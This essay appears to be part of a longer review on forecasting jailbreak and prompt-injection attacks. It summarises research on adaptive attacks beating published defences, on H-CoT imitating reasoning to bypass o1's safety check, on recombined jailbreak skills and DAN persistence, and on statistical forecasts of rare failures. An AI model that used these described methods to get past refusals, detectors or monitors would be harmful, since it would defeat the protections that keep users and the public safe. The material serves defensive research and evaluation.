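A developer who could predict an attack wouldn't have to wait for somebody to report it. The easiest prediction is that a newly announced defence will fail once somebody designs an attack specifically against it. Researchers began testing this prediction years before ChatGPT, on programs that classify images.

### The record of adaptive attacks

An attacker can make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The attacker uses the gradient to choose the changes, much as GCG uses it to choose tokens. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven made the gradient useless, for example by adding a step that has no gradient or by altering the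 image at random before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the awkward step when calculating the gradient, and averaged out the randomness over many runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The other two defences were classifiers trained on altered images, which kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. The 47% result didn't contradict the designers' claims.

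Designers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing, and by 2020 nearly all of them were reporting tests with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences, almost all with such tests, and substantially weakened every one with existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

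Language model researchers then returned to the older practice of testing defences on fixed sets of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Its automated attacks repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the best prompts to write new ones. One attack used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the prompts. The researchers checked successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the automated judge.

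| Type of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Repeating the user's request | above 95% |
| | RPO, an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | above 90% each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
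| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | beaten in every case |

The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but 96% of the adaptive attacks. MELON runs the model twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing a planted instruction. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about this check and 95% of the time with information about how it worked.

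More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the people collectively succeeded in all of them. Against image classifiers, simple algorithms had been far better than people at finding attacks. Someone extrapolating from image classifiers would have correctly predicted that the defences would fail, but not that people would still be the better attackers in 2025.

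Zou and colleagues suspected the first part of this in July 2023, that defences for language models would fail as defences for image classifiers had. Circuit breakers, a defence Zou later helped design, were among the 12 that failed.

### How much the record proves

Across the three studies, the attackers broke or weakened 32 of 34 defences (94%). This is probably higher than the rate for all defences, because of how the researchers chose which ones to test. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with mathematical proofs of security and one whose designers claimed it worked only against attackers who couldn't see inside the model. Nasr and colleagues chose their 12 as examples of several common techniques, and didn't include a system like CaMeL or Anthropic's classifiers.

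Tramèr and colleagues were more careful about this. They chose defences that had passed review at a major conference, took only one example of each idea, and reported every result from their initial selection. But they still chose the examples to teach other researchers how to attack, rather than at random.

The three studies also aren't independent. Nicholas Carlini worked on all of them and Florian Tramèr on two, so the results partly reflect the skill of a few exceptionally good attackers. A team that failed to break a defence would also have less to publish. Even if the 12 language-model defences had been a random sample, the failure of all 12 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as low as 78%.

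A bigger weakness of this forecast is that it doesn't say when a defence will fail or how much work it will take to beat. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how hard it was. Against the detectors, their search also had access to the detector's confidence score for each prompt, which a real attacker often can't see. A forecast that said only "it will fail" would have been right about both a detector that fails in an afternoon and Anthropic's classifiers, which took far more work to beat.

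The forecast is still useful for deciding how much to trust a new defence. If its designers report that almost no attacks from a fixed set of old ones succeed, the three studies suggest ignoring that result until skilled outsiders have tried to break the defence. But the record of failures gives a developer choosing between two defences little help in judging which will be harder to break.

### The forecasting contest of 2021

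In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Jailbroken*, set up a contest in which forecasters predicted AI progress. It ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, with a $5,000 prize pool for each of four questions. The forecasters gave probabilities for the best score any AI system would have achieved by 30 June in each of the next four years. One question was about robustness, measured by how accurately a classifier could label the small photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, after an attacker had slightly altered them.

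| Test | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Labelling altered photographs | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only area where progress was slower than the forecasters expected. Their forecast was fairly good, missing by 3.8 points, and the result was within their 90% range. The results in mathematics and exam questions were both outside the 90% ranges for those subjects. Steinhardt worried that capabilities were advancing quickly while robustness, a safety property, was advancing slowly.

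Classifiers eventually reached the score that forecasters had expected for June 2022, but up to 18 months late. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a best score of 71% in December 2023, up from 44% six years earlier, an average gain of 4.5 points a year. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that extra computation improved robustness less than it improved ordinary accuracy.

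Researchers have since tried to predict robustness directly from computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that, with the methods of the time, accuracy on altered photographs would level off near 90% however much computation a developer used. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Part of the limit came from the test, because about 10% of the attacks changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted.

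These results are only a loose guide to jailbreaks. The image attacker can change each pixel only by a small fixed amount, while someone attacking a chatbot can write anything. Extrapolating from images would also have underestimated how hard attacks would be, because the leading companies' models became much harder to jailbreak between 2023 and 2026. This was partly because the companies added classifiers and monitoring around the models, which the image test doesn't allow for.

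Steinhardt's next review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), covered only the mathematics and exam questions. He had published his own forecasts for these, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, close to what he had expected. His informal guesses the year before had been poor, and he thought experts might forecast well with some training and the right incentives. Two questions are far too few to establish that, but it would be worth having such experts forecast jailbreaks.

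### Are new attacks made from old parts?

A simple prediction is that the next attack will belong to a known type, and this fits nearly all the recent attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey. A more specific prediction is that attackers will make new jailbreaks by recombining tricks from earlier ones. If so, a developer could collect the tricks and train a model against combinations nobody has used yet.

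*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) tests this idea on attacks from 32 papers published over two years. It breaks each attack into skills, such as inventing a fictional setting, and merges similar skills into a smaller dictionary. It then describes an attack as a weighted sum of dictionary entries:

attack ≈ *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*s*ₖ

Each *s* is a skill, and most of the weights *w* are zero, so a good description uses only a few skills. Skills from earlier attacks explained later attacks well, and the explanations improved as the dictionary of skills grew. Training a model on varied combinations of skills also made it more resistant to attacks it hadn't seen, including attacks spread over several turns.

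The training result is better evidence than the explanations. A larger dictionary gives more ways to describe any attack, so the fit should improve somewhat even if the later attacks contain something new. A model trying to resist an unseen attack, however, could fail. Skills learned from published papers would still be a poor guide to an attack that needs no such skill. For example, Best-of-N relied on random changes and repeated attempts, which are hard to describe as a new combination of persuasive tricks.

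Other work also treats jailbreaks as combinations. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker who combines skills to hide what they want. In this model, the attacker's best strategy is closely related to many existing jailbreaks, and the attacker has inherent advantages. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, one common kind of automated red-teaming already takes tactics from large public collections and combines them at random. Researchers at Capital One have proposed a system that keeps these tactics but adds a way to learn from earlier attempts.

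A developer that knows the next attack will combine techniques still doesn't know which ones. FAR.AI's collection of 67 techniques allows 47,905 combinations of three. But the knowledge is useful, because the developer can test a random sample of combinations, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.5.

Tricks also seem to outlast the particular prompts that use them. In the *CASCADE* test, the original DAN prompt worked on 95% of harmful requests to the old Vicuna model, 33% of those to GPT-3.5, none to GPT-4o and 1% to Claude Sonnet 4. Plain requests worked more often than DAN on GPT-4o and Claude, so the persona had become a warning sign. Wei and colleagues had tested another method in 2023, which was to forbid the usual wording of a refusal. It still worked on 38% of requests to GPT-4o, though only 8% of those to Claude. A company can predict fairly safely that a famous prompt will stop working on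 its later models, but not that the underlying trick will stop working too.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that go with successful jailbreaks, and concluded that different attack methods exploit distinct features. This is a reason to doubt that a single defence could cover all the combinations, since two prompts that look alike to a person might need different defences.

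### Extrapolating to rare failures

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions. A failure too rare to appear in the test could then happen every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures in advance.

They start by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did so once. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting an answer. For each prompt with probability *p*, they calculate a score:

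*s* = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises as the harmful answer becomes more likely. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests how the highest score should grow with the number of prompts *n*:

highest score ≈ *c* + *k* log *n*

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Undoing the logarithms gives a power law, in which −log *p* for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. This power law gives the risk from the single worst prompt, whereas the similar curve for Best-of-N gives the share of requests that succeed after many attempts.

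In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If *p* is this chance, −log *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast lowers it by a third again for each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

| Prompts | −log *p* of the worst prompt | Chance of a harmful answer |
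|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that a set of 100,000 prompts would include one that causes a failure about once in 60 tries.

Small risks from individual prompts can also add up. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

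### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst prompt among up to 90,000. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is much lower than the probability of getting a harmful answer of any kind.

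The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250, for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method did better with more data. When it forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

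The direction of the errors matters too, because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The extreme-value method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve's.

In a smaller experiment, closer to what a developer would want to know, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. They used only substances for which none of the first 100 prompts worked more than half the time. The method's forecasts of the worst prompt's success rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. In three cases out of four, it correctly predicted whether that rate would pass 50%.

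The method can also help red-teamers decide whether to spend their budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer, better ones from an expensive model. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

All these forecasts assume that the prompts after release come from the same source as the prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model, which their experiments don't cover. If a test in early 2023 had used only English role-play, extrapolating from it would not have revealed that GPT-4 was weak in Zulu. Developers can use the method to estimate how often a known kind of attack will succeed at a larger scale, but not to anticipate a new attack family.

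### Predicting which models are weak

A company may have dozens of versions of a model that differ in their system prompts or further training, and testing each against thousands of jailbreaks is slow. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) asked whether a few test prompts would show which models were easiest to jailbreak.

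Their method compares a new model's answers with those of models that somebody has already tested. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers so that similar answers get similar lists. The distance between two models depends on how much their lists differ across the *m* prompts:

distance = (1/√*m*) × ‖answers of model A − answers of model B‖

From these distances, Helm and colleagues draw a kind of map on which models that answer alike are close together. They estimate a new model's attack success rate from its position on the map, and combine this with the rate they observe directly:

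prediction = α × observed rate + (1 − α) × estimate from the map

With one test prompt, the best value of α, the weight given to the direct test, was about 17%. If that prompt succeeded and the rate from the map was 20%, the prediction would be 0.17 × 100% + 0.83 × 20%, or about 34%. With 50 prompts, α rose to 84%, so the prediction depended mostly on the direct test.

Helm and colleagues had results for 79 models on 2,622 attack prompts, and repeatedly used 50 of the models to predict how vulnerable the other 29 were. With 50 prompts per model, about 2% of the full test, the method combining the map with direct testing scored 0.94 at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.25. The map alone scored 0.87. Direct testing alone did nearly as well as the combination when there were many prompts, so much of the 0.94 comes from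 testing each model on the 50 prompts.

The map was most useful with five prompts or fewer. With five, adding the map and the observed rate to a standard statistical method from educational testing reduced the average error from 12.5 to 10.8 percentage points. Harmless prompts worked about as well as typical harmful ones for placing a model on the map. How a model generally answers apparently gives some indication of how it will respond to an attack, so a tester could get this information without sending harmful prompts.

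Helm and colleagues also used the map to choose defences. They found the best defensive prompt for a few models, then gave each remaining model the prompt from whichever of those was nearest on the map. This worked slightly better than using a prompt from another model by the same company, and prompts from three well-chosen models were enough to cover the whole group.

This isn't a forecast, for two reasons. Helm and colleagues split the models at random, so a model in the test group could have a close relative of the same age in the other group. They also used the same collection of attacks throughout. A stricter test would use models released before some date to predict the weaknesses of later ones, including weaknesses to a kind of attack that didn't exist when the earlier models were tested. The study's main judge also relied on a list of stock refusal phrases, although a second judge,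 an AI model, ranked the models similarly.

### Do attacks follow new capabilities?

Greshake and colleagues predicted prompt injection against AI assistants by looking at products that companies were about to release. Their success suggests that each new capability soon brings a new kind of attack. One reason to expect this is mismatched generalization, the gap between a model's skills and its safety training.

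Five capabilities give a rough test of whether new attacks can be predicted: tools, fine-tuning services, long context, images and visible reasoning. For images, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) showed that an altered picture could make open models answer harmful requests.

Visible reasoning is the most recent of the five. When a model shows its thinking, an attacker can see how it decides whether to refuse. *H-CoT* (2025) used this to write prompts that imitated the model's reasoning, so that the model acted as if it had already finished its safety check. The refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 fell from 98% to under 2%. The harmful details that Wu and colleagues found in the reasoning are a separate weakness.

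The table compares an early public release of each capability with an early published attack on it. Delays are in whole months.

| Capability | Release | Published attack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and tools | Bing Chat, February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues, February 2023 | Under 1 month |
| Reading images | LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, April 2023 | *Visual Adversarial Examples*, June 2023 | 2 months |
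| Paid fine-tuning of a chat model | GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | Qi and colleagues, October 2023 | 2 months |
| Long context | Claude with 100,000 tokens, May 2023 | Anil and colleagues, April 2024 | 11 months |
| Visible reasoning | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | *H-CoT*, February 2025 | 1 month |

The median delay was two months, and all five attacks appeared within a year. A developer who had followed the rule would have known to test each of these features before release.

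These dates depend on choices made with hindsight, though. The delay for long context could be measured from February 2024, when Google announced Gemini 1.5 with a million-token window. It would then be two months instead of 11. The delay for images could be measured from September 2023, when OpenAI let ChatGPT users upload pictures. The attack came three months before that release. Making both changes lowers the median delay only to one month, but a forecaster would have had to choose the starting dates in advance.

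A more serious problem is that the five capabilities in the table were chosen because attacks followed them. A fair test would list every major feature that AI companies released, without looking at the attacks, and then count how many led to a new attack family within a year. It would also need a comparison, because so many people now publish jailbreaks that some attack will appear within months of almost any release, whether or not the new feature caused it.

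The rule also misses several families of attack. GCG's strings didn't depend on a new chatbot feature, although the search for them needed open-weight models. Best-of-N needed only the ability to ask again, which ChatGPT users had from launch, two years before the paper appeared. The attacks on Anthropic's classifiers followed a new defence. Translation could count either way, since GPT-4 understood more languages than earlier models but OpenAI didn't release this as a separate feature. If any improvement in a model counts as a new capability, the rule fits nearly every attack and is of little use for forecasting.

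It's also unclear whether greater capability makes a model easier or harder to attack. In *Endless jailbreaks with bijection learning* (2025), more capable models were more severely affected by an attack that relied on their ability to learn from the prompt. But in the capability-gap curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted, attacks were less successful when the target was stronger than the attacker. Both can be true, because one attack exploits a skill that weaker models lack and the other depends on outwitting the target. To predict how greater capability will affect a model's vulnerability, a forecaster would need to know which kind of attack will be used.

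Even when the rule is right, it gives only a broad idea of the attack. Someone could have predicted in 2024 that attackers would exploit visible reasoning. That prediction would have been right whether attackers imitated the reasoning, read harmful details in it or used it to see why a prompt had failed, but each of these needs a different defense. The rule is therefore more useful for deciding what to red-team than for training a model against a particular attack in advance.

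### Forecasts that somebody could score

Public forecasts that give a date and a number for jailbreaks are hard to find. None of the questions in Steinhardt's 2021 contest was about jailbreaks. The forecasts he compared in *AI forecasting two years in* were all about mathematics and exam questions. They came from Hypermind, Metaculus (another forecasting site), and a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records.

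One difficulty is agreeing on how to settle a forecast. For altered photographs, researchers keep a public leaderboard that uses a standard set of attacks, so forecasters can easily check the best score. But a question such as "Will somebody jailbreak the next Claude?" would almost certainly resolve as yes, and people would argue about whether a partial answer from the model counted as a jailbreak, as they did over Fable 5.

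FAR.AI's method could provide a better question. Forecasters could estimate the probability that 1,000 random combinations of its 67 techniques will include a universal jailbreak for a company's next model, using the same requests and judge as in 2026. The 2026 results differed widely between companies, so the answer isn't obvious for every company. Forecasters could also predict whether a technique outside the 67 will appear by a given date and work on a model that resists all 67. Because they would answer before seeing the attack, this would test whether anyone can predict a new family of attacks.
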